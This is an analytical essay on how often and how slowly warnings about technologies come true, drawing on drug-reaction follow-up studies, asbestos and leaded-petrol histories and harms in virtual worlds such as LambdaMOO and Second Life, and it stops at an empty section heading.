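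Magid also lists products that should have caused more alarm, including asbestos, tobacco, CFCs and lead in paint and petrol. He says many of them met little or no public outcry until years after their introduction. This is compatible with the European Environment Agency's case, because a warning can go unheeded without any public outcry, as the factory inspector's warning about asbestos did. The public may worry too much about the media it sees children using every day and too little about dust and fumes in factories.

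### How much repetition proves

None of these authors set out to count how many alarms came true. They chose examples that illustrate a pattern, so their histories have the same selection bias as ACSH's list of unfounded scares. Orben and Thierer also write mostly about media and information technology, while the European Environment Agency's cases are mostly chemicals, drugs and other physical hazards. Warnings about substances may usually be right and warnings about media usually wrong, but two hand-picked lists cannot establish that.

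Even a long run of false alarms about media would not show that the next one is false. Orben finds that researchers asked nearly identical questions about addiction to radio, comics, television and video games before they asked them about social media. Suppose all four earlier alarms were false, an assumption that favors the case for recurring panics, since the effects of violence on screen are disputed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a short run of trials by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. By this rule, the chance that the fifth alarm is true would be (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 17%. The estimate would fall below 5% only after nineteen false alarms in a row.

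The formula also doesn't account for possible differences between media. American children reported about 10 hours of media use a week in 1934. Fifty years later they spent nearly 15 hours a week on television alone, and by 2019 British children were online for more than 20 hours a week. If harm depends on how long children use a medium, the harmlessness of radio is only weak evidence that phones are harmless.

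## What share came true when a fixed list was followed up

Researchers have tried to measure how often warnings come true by fixing a list of warnings first and looking up the outcomes later. They have done this for public controversies about health, doctors' reports of drug reactions, and topics that conservationists expected to become important. Nobody has confirmed any of the warnings on one list, while about three in four on another were right. The researchers worked carefully, but they chose and scored their lists so differently that the percentages mean little unless the reader knows how each was produced.

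### Thirty-one public controversies

Edward Lawless and his team, whose case studies Mazur later reused, began with more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. They chose 45 for detailed study and tried to make the set representative, but did not follow strict criteria. They left out transport accidents, industrial fires and unsafe working conditions.

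Mazur's follow-up covers 31 health warnings from this collection, about technologies including fluoridated water, DDT, contraceptive pills and nuclear weapons tests. According to Resources, 18 of them rested on real threats to health and 13 did not, so 58% came true. The true warnings included one about thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, and the false ones included one about cranberries that growers had treated with a suspected carcinogen.

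With only 31 cases, the result could be far off by chance. If the cases were a random sample from a large population of similar controversies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 74%. That is enough to reject the claims that nearly all such warnings are right or that nearly all are false alarms, but it leaves open whether more than half come true. The real uncertainty is greater because Lawless did not choose the cases at random.

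Mazur also had to give each case one of two verdicts, whereas Hansen and Tickner left 32 of their 88 cases undecided. Mazur knew that critics would call his verdicts political, since experts who favour a technology tend to rate its risks lower than its opponents do. He argues that scientists eventually agree about many alleged hazards. A single verdict is still hard to give when a warning contains two claims. For example, critics of DDT said that it harmed wildlife and caused cancer in people, and either claim could be true without the other.

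More seriously, Lawless left out unsafe working conditions, the hazard in many of the European Environment Agency's histories, including those of vinyl chloride and benzene. He also included only episodes that had reached the news. A reviewer for *Choice* observed that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that received no hype, went unheeded and later proved true. The 58% figure is too low for warnings in general if unpublicized warnings are right more often than famous ones, and too high if technical journals contain many mistaken warnings that were forgotten.

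### Drug reactions first reported in 1963

Medical journals contain warnings that never became famous, so a follow-up study can include them. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) searched the 1963 issues of four leading British and American journals for the first report of each suspected reaction. Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, wanted to know how many false alarms officials would face if they investigated every first alert. He chose 1963 partly because Britain introduced its "yellow card" scheme, through which doctors report suspected reactions, a year later. That choice also left 18 years for other evidence to confirm or refute the reports.

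Venning found 52 first reports. Five came from deliberate studies of effects that researchers already had reason to expect, and all five proved correct. The other 47 were anecdotes, many of them about a single patient. He readily accepted 14 of these because the reaction was immediate, occurred where the drug was applied, or was already known from another form or brand of the drug. Another 14 contained convincing evidence, such as a reaction that returned when the patient took the drug again.

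That left 19 reports that a careful reader in 1963 would have wanted to check. Venning looked for confirmation in three textbooks, two computerised databases and the health department's files, which included death certificates that mentioned a drug. He found it for seven, including reports that contraceptive pills could cause heart attacks and that the antidepressant amitriptyline could damage nerves. The other 12 remained unverified.

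Venning's headline result is that 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports, or 74%, were clearly correct. But 28 of those 35 got their verdict from evidence in the original report. Among the warnings that were doubtful when they appeared, only 7 of 19 came true, or 37%. His counts show how far the share depends on which reports stay on the list:

| Reports on the list | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All first reports | 40 of 52 | 77% |
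| Without the deliberate studies | 35 of 47 | 74% |
| Also without the 14 obvious reactions | 21 of 33 | 64% |
| Only those unconvincing at the time | 7 of 19 | 37% |

The rows near the top of this table show how often doctors are right about drug reactions. The bottom row is more relevant to a new report with little evidence behind it. The share there is half as large and, because it comes from 19 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 59%.

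Even 37% may be too low. Eight of the 12 unverified reports described rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and no journal had published another case linked to the same drug. These reports may have been false alarms, or the reactions may have been real but so rare that they hardly ever happened again. The other four concerned common problems such as hair loss and miscarriage. Many people have these problems without taking the drug, so only a study of a large population could show whether the drug was responsible. Venning therefore treats a false-alarm rate of about two-thirds among the doubtful reports as the worst case.

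A warning can prevent the cases that would confirm it. One report described two patients who suffered liver damage after taking the antidepressant phenoxypropazine. The report was convincing because five related drugs had already caused liver damage. Phenoxypropazine was then taken off the market, so no further cases could appear. Venning counted the warning as correct, but a researcher who required later confirmation would have had to count it as unverified.

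### The reports that nobody checked

Yoon Loke and others published a similar study with stricter requirements in 2006. They took 63 suspected drug reactions that five medical journals had reported in 1997, leaving out any that earlier publications had described and the standard references already listed. In 2003 they searched for follow-up studies. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, restate the finding that 52 of the 63 reports had received no detailed evaluation and that controlled studies supported only three.

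It would be easy to report this as a success rate of 5%, since 3 divided by 63 is 0.048. But that treats 52 unanswered questions as 52 false alarms. Dropping the unchecked reports leaves 11, of which three had support from controlled studies:

3 / (63 − 52) = 3 / 11 = 27%

The higher figure is a fair estimate for all 63 reports only if the 11 that somebody evaluated resembled the 52 that nobody did. Researchers may have picked the most plausible suspicions to investigate. If the unchecked reports were half as likely to be true as the checked ones, about seven of the 52 would be true, for a total of ten out of 63, or 16%. If researchers instead neglected the strongest suspicions, and the unchecked reports were twice as likely to be true, the share would be about 50%. The counts are not enough to determine which assumption is right. Some of the other eight evaluated reports may also be true,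 because a controlled study can fail to support a report without refuting it.

Counting a warning as true once a reference work lists the reaction gives a different share. British reference works covered 48 of the drugs in the study. The compendium of product information later added the suspected reaction for 15 of them (31%), and the *British National Formulary*, a standard guide for prescribers, added it for seven (15%). Only one of the additions in each work concerned a confirmed reaction. An official label can thus repeat a warning without adding evidence for it, so anyone who checks old warnings against reference books will count some of these repetitions as proof.

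The 2024 study applied the same approach to warnings that researchers extract from databases. Health agencies collect millions of reports from doctors and patients about bad events that followed a treatment. In a "disproportionality analysis", a researcher compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug and in reports about other drugs. If fainting makes up 5% of reports about a new drug but only 1% of reports about others, the difference is a signal that the new drug may cause fainting.

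Loke and colleagues found 56 new signals of this kind, concerning 24 drugs, in studies published from 2017 to 2021. When they searched for follow-ups in June 2023, they found no study that confirmed any of the 56. One study counted against a signal, finding no link between certain antiviral drugs and adverse birth outcomes, though an earlier analysis had linked the drugs to miscarriage. Other papers had cited the original studies a median of seven times, so scientists had noticed the warnings, but apart from that study they had not tested them.

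Many of these signals are probably false. Nobody knows how many people took each drug without trouble, and the illness that led to the prescription may have caused the event. The data are free and an online calculator gives a result within seconds, so a researcher can run hundreds of comparisons and publish the few that look striking. Still, the fact that none of the 56 signals was confirmed mostly reflects how little follow-up took place. The oldest signals were about six years old and the newest less than two.

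### Conservation topics from 2009

In 2006 President George Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. According to the Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later, although they might have foreseen them if they had been looking. The ecologist William Sutherland and his colleagues responded to this missed harm in 2009 with a "horizon scan", which lists little-known developments that could affect the world's plants and animals, and they have repeated it every year since.

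Ten years later, the group assessed how each of the 15 topics on its first list had developed in the scientific literature and the news (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019, *Ten years on*). Five appeared to have become widely prominent and to have had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. Counting the topics with widespread or moderate effects as successes gives 11 out of 15, or 73%, while counting only those with widespread effects gives 33%.

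Many of the topics were not warnings, so neither figure measures the share of warnings that came true. The topics with widespread effects include microplastic pollution, which was a warning, but also synthetic meat, which might spare land now used for livestock, and mobile sensors for monitoring the environment. A topic could count as a success by becoming useful. The reviewers also considered prominence along with effects, and a topic can get heavy news coverage without affecting wildlife much. They were partly judging their own forecasts, since the same group had drawn up the original list.

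The topics on such a list have also been strictly selected. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, by Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, describes how 32 participants consulted more than 600 people and put forward 96 topics. Each participant privately scored the topics from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and for possible impact, good or bad. The group discussed 36 of them at a workshop, scored them again and kept the top 15. We would expect these 15 to come true more often than the 81 rejected topics, but nobody has published a follow-up of the rejected topics, which would show whether the experts' votes improved the list.

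The annual scans now include short reviews of the topics from a decade earlier, but these don't provide a success rate. The 2025 review covers only topics from 2015 that the group had "correctly identified as increasing in impact", so it leaves out failures. One of its successes depends on comparing two different measures. In 2015 the group reported a projection that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, and the review says adoption far exceeded this because electric cars made up about 5% of *sales* that year. When electric cars are spreading quickly, their share of new sales is well above their share of all cars on the road, so the comparison doesn't show that the projection was too low.

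The scans also come closest to a follow-up of warnings about digital technology. Ockendon, Broad and colleagues (2015), in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*, listed 15 topics, and Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, look back at six of them. Three are digital: artificial superintelligence, sound recorders that detect illegal logging and hunting, and satellite tracking of ships. The recorders and ship tracking were mainly opportunities, and both have advanced. On superintelligence, the earlier team discussed possible applications and asked whether anyone was considering the environment. The later team cites AI that identifies species and analyses recordings as evidence of rapid development, and worries that funding may shift towards large organisations that do research remotely. These advances are real,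 but they are in ordinary AI tools, and the team still describes the funding shift as a risk. They show that the subject grew in importance, which is much easier to predict than a particular harm.

Another of the six topics may be a harm that was averted. The 2016 scan warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement banning such fishing for at least 16 years came into force in 2021. Sutherland and colleagues say they cannot tell whether including a topic in a scan changed what happened to it.

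### Why the results differ so much

The main results are these, from lowest to highest.

| Study and list | Time allowed | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loke and colleagues: 56 database signals, 2017–2021 | About 2–6 years | A later study confirmed the reaction | 0 (0%) |
| Loke's 2006 study: 63 case reports from 1997 | About 6 years | Controlled studies supported the reaction | 3 (5%) |
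| Venning: 19 doubtful reports from 1963 | 18 years | Later evidence verified the reaction | 7 (37%) |
| Mazur: 31 health controversies, 1948–1971 | 30–50 years | Later science showed a real threat | 18 (58%) |
| Sutherland and colleagues: 15 conservation topics from 2009 | 10 years | Moderate or widespread effects, good or bad | 11 (73%) |
| Venning: all 47 anecdotal reports from 1963 | Up to 18 years | Convincing at the time or verified later | 35 (74%) |

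The studies of the 1963 and 1997 reports used different rules, so the gap between their results doesn't show that doctors had become much worse at spotting drug reactions. Venning accepted a report if the evidence in it was strong enough, as when a patient collapsed just after an injection. The 2006 study looked for controlled research, which nobody is likely to organise for such a case. Venning's share would fall sharply under the stricter rule, and his rule would probably accept more than 5% of the 1997 reports.

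The two studies are more comparable when both are limited to reports that somebody had to investigate. Of these, 7 of Venning's 19 (37%) came true, as did 3 of Loke's 11 (27%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The comparison is still rough, because Loke's 11 may include reports that Venning would have accepted at once, but it shows no sign that the quality of the warnings fell sharply.

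Short follow-ups also miss some true warnings, even when researchers are investigating them. Researchers first verified the 1963 warning about contraceptive pills and heart attacks seven years after publication. If Venning had stopped after six years, as the 2006 study did, this warning would have counted as unverified.

Loke and colleagues describe two other studies that show how the choice of cases can change how accurate the same method appears. In one, researchers compared database signals for 125 side effects of randomly selected drugs with the findings of systematic reviews, and the two agreed only weakly. In the other, researchers examined 15 reactions for which the evidence was already strong enough to justify action by European regulators, and the signals agreed well with other studies.

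### Why no single rate fits every technology

The average across all the lists depends on how many untested warnings they include. Counting each list once and including all 47 of Venning's anecdotal reports gives 67 successes among 212 warnings, or 32%. More than half of the 212 come from Loke's two lists, where hardly anyone checked the claims. Adding another 200 untested database signals would lower the average to 16%, even though nothing about the other warnings would have changed.

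The share also depends on how readily people issue warnings. Suppose a technology has ten real dangers. If cautious experts issue 20 warnings and identify all ten dangers, half of the warnings come true. If anyone with a computer can issue a warning and 200 appear, the share falls to 5%, even though the technology is just as dangerous. A low share can be a sign that warnings were easy to issue, and a high one may mean that people spoke up only when they were nearly certain.

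Some harms are also far easier to confirm than others. If a drug is suspected of causing a rash, a doctor can stop the drug, see whether the rash fades and sometimes give the drug again. That test isn't possible for a pesticide suspected of causing cancer after 30 years, or for a change that reaches a whole society at once. Eighteen years is ample time to confirm a rash but may be too short for these other harms, so judging slow harms by a rate from drug research could make them look like false alarms.

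These lists are therefore most useful for warnings that resemble the ones on them. Venning's 37% is a reasonable starting point for a doctor's first report of a drug reaction without strong evidence, and Mazur's 58% is better than a guess for a public scare about a product's health effects. Neither list helps much with claims that a digital product damages friendships, privacy or children's attention. The conservation scans do include digital technology, but their reviewers asked how much it had spread and what difference it had made to conservation, so a high score is of little use in judging whether warnings of social harm were right.

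## How long harms took to appear and to be accepted

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned that asbestos dust was sharp, jagged and injurious. Eight years later, a government inquiry into industrial diseases did not include asbestos among the causes. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, covers what happened over the next century, and we can use its dates to work out all three delays: to first harm, to accepted proof and to an effective response.

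### Asbestos

Workers were already ill when Deane wrote, so the delay to first harm was negative. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease. The man said he had worked for ten years in the riskiest room of an asbestos factory, and that the other nine people there when he started had all died. Nobody checked the nine deaths. Murray told the government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took more trouble over dust, which made the disease less likely. The same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

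Accepted proof came in 1930, after 32 years. Two British officials, Merewether and Price, studied 363 asbestos workers and found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and in none with less than four. These figures were probably too low, because they excluded anyone who had left through ill health. Some American and Canadian insurers were already refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918.

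The date of the effective response is more debatable. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931, but officials brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969, and the rules did not cover people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers. If only the 1999 ban counts as effective, the delay was 101 years.

Doctors began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and German authorities accepted the link in 1938. In Britain, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found in 1955 that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The British government did not start compensating workers with the disease for another 30 years, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

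Mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, took far less time to link to asbestos. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases, 45 of them in people who had been exposed to asbestos, and by 1964 most experts agreed on the cause. The disease appears on average about 40 years after first exposure. Proof can follow a warning quickly even when a disease is slow, because the warning may come only when people fall ill, long after exposure and too late to protect them.

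### Leaded petrol

In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from the new petrol additive would hang over busy roads. General Motors replied that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect, but admitted that it had no experimental data. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that in October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant died within days of one another after hallucinations and other signs of poisoning, and that at least six had died at two other sites. The deaths proved that the additive was poisonous, but Clark had warned about people in the street, who breathed much smaller amounts.

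At a government conference in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but cautioned that longer exposure or wider use might reveal harm, and urged the Public Health Service to continue the research. The service never did, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies.

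Their leading expert, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and therefore fairly harmless. When critics objected that the second group had been exposed too, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead there as well. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before the industrial revolution. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) presents Patterson as Kehoe's great opponent. *Lead in petrol* (1990) summarises national surveys in the United States, which showed that average blood lead fell from 1976, closely following the decline in the use of lead in petrol.

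Accepted proof therefore came about 50 years after the warning. The first harm to the public can't be dated because nobody was measuring it. The phase-out of leaded petrol began in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, the devices that clean car exhaust. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, American regulators added a rule on health grounds because they feared that someone would invent a converter without platinum and leaded petrol would return. The industry fought this rule all the way to the Supreme Court and lost.

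### Contraceptive pills and other drugs

The warning that contraceptive pills could cause heart attacks appeared in *The Lancet* in 1963. Venning recounts that researchers first verified it seven years later, and that doctors generally accepted it only after controlled studies in 1976, 13 years after the warning. An effective response came sooner, in December 1969, when British regulators advised doctors to prescribe pills with less oestrogen because higher doses seemed to cause more blood clots.

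| Warning | Delay to first harm | Delay to accepted proof | Delay to effective response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust injures the lungs (1898) | Below zero | 32 years | 101 years to the British ban |
| Leaded petrol poisons the public (1922) | Unknown; workers died within about 2 years | About 50 years | About 50 years to the start of the US phase-out |
| Contraceptive pills can cause heart attacks (1963) | Below zero | 13 years (first verified after 7) | About 6 years |

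Three famous cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but Venning went on to examine how doctors had discovered 18 important drug reactions. He reported in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983) that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. IV* (1983) found that formal proof came from studies that started with the disease, never from following people who took the drug. These were mostly case-control studies, in which researchers compare what people with an illness took with what people without it took.

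A rare harm is easier to detect by starting with patients who have the illness than by following people who take the drug. Suppose a drug causes one extra heart attack a year among every 10,000 users. A researcher who follows 5,000 users for two years can expect to see one extra case, which nobody would notice. A researcher who starts with 200 heart attack patients has plenty of cases from the first day. Venning therefore recommended that, until health services could link prescription records to illness records, someone should review every published first alert and quickly start a study of patients with the suspected illness. On his evidence, much of the delay came from using the wrong method or starting late.

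*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers a much larger group of drugs, almost all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The first report of the adverse reaction appeared a median of eight years after the drug went on sale, and the first withdrawal in any country came a median of six years after that report. For a quarter of the drugs, the delay between report and withdrawal was 15 years or more, and quicker reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals.

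For drugs launched after 1960, the two medians were only four and three years. Better monitoring probably explains part of the improvement, as Onakpoya and colleagues suggest, but part of it may arise because newer drugs have had less time to be withdrawn. The list could include a drug launched in 1960 even if its withdrawal took 53 years, but one launched in 2005 only if both the report and the withdrawal came within eight years, so the slow cases among newer drugs are still missing.

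Often the first report of a harm takes years to appear, and officials then act quickly. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* covers cases from 1997 to 2019. Articles about the reactions appeared a median of 7.5 years after US approval. Ten of the 13 new safety warnings for these products came in the same year as the first article or the year after.

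### What makes a delay long

Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure to asbestos. Each time researchers measured the damage, factories had since reduced their dust, so managers could say that the figures reflected past conditions. Nobody could test that claim for another two decades, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". At a New York conference in 1964, researchers who had studied workers at a factory in Rochdale suggested that the special dangers of the job might have been completely eliminated. Neither British inspectors nor the American doctor Irving Selikoff found any such decline.

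Workers' own experience could also mislead them. In the 1980s, employees at British asbestos plants pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, a group that excluded anyone asbestos had killed. Deane had described the same mistake in 1898.

The speed at which people adopt a technology also affects how long its harms take to appear. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol could study only the exposures of its time, and emissions did not peak until the mid-1970s. European imports of asbestos peaked in the same decade, more than 70 years after Deane's report. Rapid adoption makes a harm visible sooner but can injure many people first. Thalidomide had been on sale for only a few years when doctors recognised that it caused birth defects, but by then it had affected about 9,000 babies, according to the James Lind Library's *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify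 adverse effects*.

Some harms are harder to recognise than others. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports a median of 5.5 years from launch to the first report for diet drugs that damaged the heart, but 15 years for those that people abused. The delay can be even shorter when the illness is sudden and monitoring is close. For three unexpected reactions listed in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, including severe liver injury from an antibiotic, American regulators issued a first advisory 20 to 30 months after release.

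Evidence can also become less clear with time. Lung cancer was still fairly rare when the German authorities accepted its link to asbestos in 1938. Cigarettes later made the disease common, which made the share due to asbestos harder to pick out. Researchers eventually found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk by five and smoking alone by ten, while the two together multiplied it by more than 50.

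Producers deliberately prolonged some of these delays. The directors of Turner Brothers, the asbestos company that had asked Doll to study its workers, tried to stop him from publishing the results. Another company refused to show Selikoff its records, so he used a trade union's instead and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 long-serving workers. When the US Bureau of Mines tested leaded petrol on animals, its contract let the Ethyl Corporation approve the drafts and required staff to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) adds that the industry financed scientists who were willing to support it.

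Resistance explains the delay over lead better than the delay over the pill. Venning says the heart attack warning was slow to be verified because common illnesses are difficult to study, and he describes no campaign by manufacturers. In the preface to its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency judged that a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. That is fair for asbestos in the decades after 1930, when officials had proof of harm and a law they seldom enforced, but it fits the years before there was proof less well.

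### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, governments could control it easily, but its effects are unknown because they appear only as people build it, sell it and arrange their lives around it. By the time the effects are known, control comes too late. Orben borrowed this last point to explain the failures of media research.

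When a disease takes decades to develop, a late ban comes too late for many people already exposed. A Dutch study that Gee and Greenberg cite projected 52,600 asbestos victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. It estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted the mesothelioma evidence, would have spared about 34,000 of them compared with the 1993 ban. The other 18,600 or so would have become victims even with the earlier ban.

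In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the law professor Edward Parson considers the dilemma real but often less severe than it sounds. Even the most disruptive technology may do harm in a familiar way, because it uses the same chemical elements as older ones. Regulators can then predict much of the danger from the materials it uses and releases. They still tend to start late, but Parson thinks they usually catch up. He expects more trouble where the mechanism of harm is new or where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, as many digital harms do.

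By this reasoning, leaded petrol should have been an easy case. A Greek physician had written in the first century that lead makes the mind give way. Control would never be easier than in 1925, when the product was about two years old, New York had banned it, the manufacturer had suspended sales, and engineers had successfully tested alcohol as a substitute. But officials had no proof that small amounts harmed the public, and they let sales resume. Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people learn about a technology by using it. Use of leaded petrol grew for 40 years, yet independent knowledge about it hardly grew.

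### Counting the warnings that are still open

Averaging the known delays underestimates how long warnings usually take to come true, because it leaves out every warning that has not yet been confirmed or refuted. The slowest warnings are the most likely to be among those.

In an invented example of ten warnings, experts accepted five after 2, 5, 9, 14 and 30 years. The other five are still open after 3, 6, 10, 12 and 20 years. The average of the known delays is 12 years and the median is 9. But three of the open warnings have already been open for more than 9 years, and their delays will be longer still if experts ever accept them.

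Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each patient only while they are under observation. Applied to warnings, the method looks at each delay after which a warning came true. It takes all the warnings followed for at least that long without coming true earlier, and calculates the fraction still unrealised after that delay. It then multiplies these fractions together.

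| Year | Warnings still being followed | Came true | Share still unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.79 × 5/6 = 0.66 |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 0.66 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 × 0/1 = 0 |

At year 5 only eight warnings count, because one has already come true and another is only three years old, so its outcome at five years is unknown. By year 14 the share still unrealised is 0.44, so an estimated 56% have come true. Simple counting gives four out of ten, or 40%, because it counts the warnings aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 as failures even though they have not yet reached year 14. The median delay also rises, from 9 years to 14.

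The end of a table like this is unreliable. The last row implies that every warning comes true within 30 years, but only because the one remaining warning happened to come true. Even the 56% is very uncertain, because with so few cases a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 92%.

The method also assumes that open warnings are as likely to come true later as the others were at the same age. That fails if the list mixes rashes with cancers, because warnings about rashes will be settled early while those about cancers stay open. Some warnings will never come true, and those known to be false should stay in the count rather than be dropped as if their outcome were unknown. If researchers had refuted the two warnings aged 10 and 12, one of the five warnings still in the count would come true at year 14, instead of one of three, and the estimate would fall from 56% to about 48%.

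Nobody can correct the figures for withdrawn drugs in this way, because Onakpoya and colleagues listed only drugs that companies or regulators had already withdrawn. Their six-year median covers only suspicions that ended in a withdrawal, so a doctor can't use it to decide how long to wait before dismissing a new suspicion.

### What a quiet decade is worth

At the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, the Ohio health official Emery Hayhurst argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisoning. Because none had appeared, he was ready to call the petrol safe. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, but his argument would have been just as weak without that conflict of interest.

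A warning that is still unconfirmed after ten years is less likely to be true, but how much less depends on how quickly the harm would appear. Suppose half of 200 warnings are true. If they concern quick reactions with a 90% chance of appearing within ten years, then after ten years 10 true warnings remain among 110 unconfirmed ones, and the chance that any one of these is true has fallen from 50% to 9%. If they concern slow diseases with only a 10% chance of appearing in that time, 90 true warnings remain among 190, and the chance is still 47%.

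The decade should also start when large numbers of people are exposed, which may be long after the warning. Among the asbestos workers Selikoff studied, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up, so a ten-year study of the same workers could have found no link to asbestos. Someone also has to be looking for harm. Between 1926 and the 1960s, millions of Americans breathed lead from petrol while its makers controlled the research, so the lack of bad news from those decades was almost no evidence of safety.

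## Virtual worlds, drones and whether the foretold harm arrived

Whether a warning counts as having come true often depends on how closely the harm must match it. A strict scorer requires the harm to happen in the way the warning described and to be caused by the same kind of actor, such as a terrorist group or a police force. A loose scorer accepts any harm of the same general kind. If someone warns that terrorists will poison a city's water and a leaking factory poisons it instead, only the loose scorer will call the warning correct.

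The choice matters a lot for virtual worlds and drones. Both drew specific warnings early on, and both have since caused harm, but often through different people or on a different scale than the warnings described.

### An assault made of text

LambdaMOO was a text-only virtual world stored on a Xerox research computer in California. Each of its thousand or more users controlled a character and typed what it said and did, and everyone in the same "room" read the result. In *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993), Julian Dibbell, a journalist who often visited LambdaMOO, described what one user did there on a Monday night in March. The user logged in from New York University as a clown called Mr. Bungle and used a "voodoo doll", a small program that attributed actions to other people's characters. Users read that two characters, legba and Starsinger, were performing sexual acts and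 injuring themselves, although their owners had typed none of this. Others threw the clown out of the room, but the program still worked from a distance.

The woman who played legba told Dibbell months later that she had been in tears as she wrote her public complaint, even though no one had been physically touched and the people involved sat at keyboards as far apart as New York and Sydney. She asked for the attacker's account to be deleted. About 50 users supported her and a dozen or so objected. An administrator eventually deleted the account, and the man came back under another name.

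Dibbell was mostly reporting an existing harm, that an attack on a character can hurt the person behind it. He also claimed that this harm would matter more as virtual worlds grew, because people might soon spend much of their lives in digital surroundings. Whether that came true depended on how many people joined those worlds.

### Warnings about Second Life

Second Life, which Linden Lab opened in 2003, replaced text with three-dimensional scenery. Users moved about as avatars they could design themselves, and traded land and clothes in a currency they could exchange for dollars. In TechRadar's *Do virtual worlds pose massive threat to online safety?*, the Cardiff criminologist Matthew Williams, who had published a book on online crime in 2006, warned of harassment and theft in such worlds and said that paedophiles could groom children there. He expected more realistic graphics to attract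 more people and so put more of them at risk.

Fraud had already occurred in virtual worlds. In *Help*, Elliott (2008), a security consultant, described Ginko Financial, a bank inside Second Life that promised 0.10% interest a day, or about 44% a year, and then collapsed. Elliott put the losses at about US$750,000, while Warren and Palmer (2010), in *Crime risks of three-dimensional virtual environments*, gave a figure of up to US$75,000. Both relied on press reports, and neither noticed the tenfold difference. The losses were in real money, though even the higher figure was less than users spent on Second Life's currency in a single day.

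Elliott also passed on a scenario in which drug dealers open 15 to 25 accounts under false names, use their profits to buy virtual land from one another, and withdraw the money as if they had earned it. He thought terrorists might do the same. No case of either has become public. In 2019, however, Valve, which makes the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, stopped players from reselling the keys to its virtual treasure chests. Criminal networks had begun using the keys to launder stolen money, and Valve believed that nearly all the keys being resold came from fraud. The method resembled the one Elliott described, but the criminals and the game were different.

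It is much harder to say how common any of this was in Second Life. Elliott wrote that "griefing", or deliberately spoiling other people's experience, had risen steeply, citing Linden Lab's published list of incidents. But Second Life had grown from 100,000 registered users at the end of 2005 to about 12 million avatars two years later, so incidents would have multiplied even if the place had become no more dangerous. Only about 1.3 million of those users had logged in during the previous 60 days. The list also depended mainly on complaints, and Warren and Palmer called for research into how often the behaviour occurred.

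Surveys give only partial evidence of how common these harms were. *Virtual Worlds*, published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reported that 30% of users had recently lost virtual property through fraud. The agency had surveyed 1,500 people in Britain, Sweden and Germany, according to ENISA's *Interview*, but they were players of online games in general, and the 30% includes losses of any size. A later questionnaire of 216 Second Life users from several countries linked sexualised female avatars to more harassment. It is useful for comparing groups of users, but such a small sample gives little indication of how many of Second Life's roughly one million monthly users suffered harassment.

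### High rates in small worlds

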